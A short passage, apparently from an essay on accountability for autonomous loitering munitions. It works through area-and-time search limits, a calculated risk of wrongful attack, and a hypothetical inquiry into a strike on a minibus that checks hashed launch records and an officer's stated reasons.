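Under the limit on area multiplied by time, a force could search 40 square kilometres for one hour or 10 square kilometres for four hours, but not 40 square kilometres for four hours. With the same traffic and error rate as before, each permitted search carries a 3.9 per cent risk of a wrongful attack.

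Suppose one of these munitions hits a minibus, and another party asks for an inquiry. The panel requests the launch time and the time limit, and both match their hashes. The limit was two hours, but a video shows the strike two hours and 40 minutes after launch. The panel can then ask why the timer failed and who had seen its test results.

If the strike was within every limit, the panel would examine the officer's reasons. A note about the local bus timetable would suggest that the officer had considered the passengers. But if the panel found the same paragraph in the records of 50 other launches, it would have good reason to doubt that anyone had considered them.
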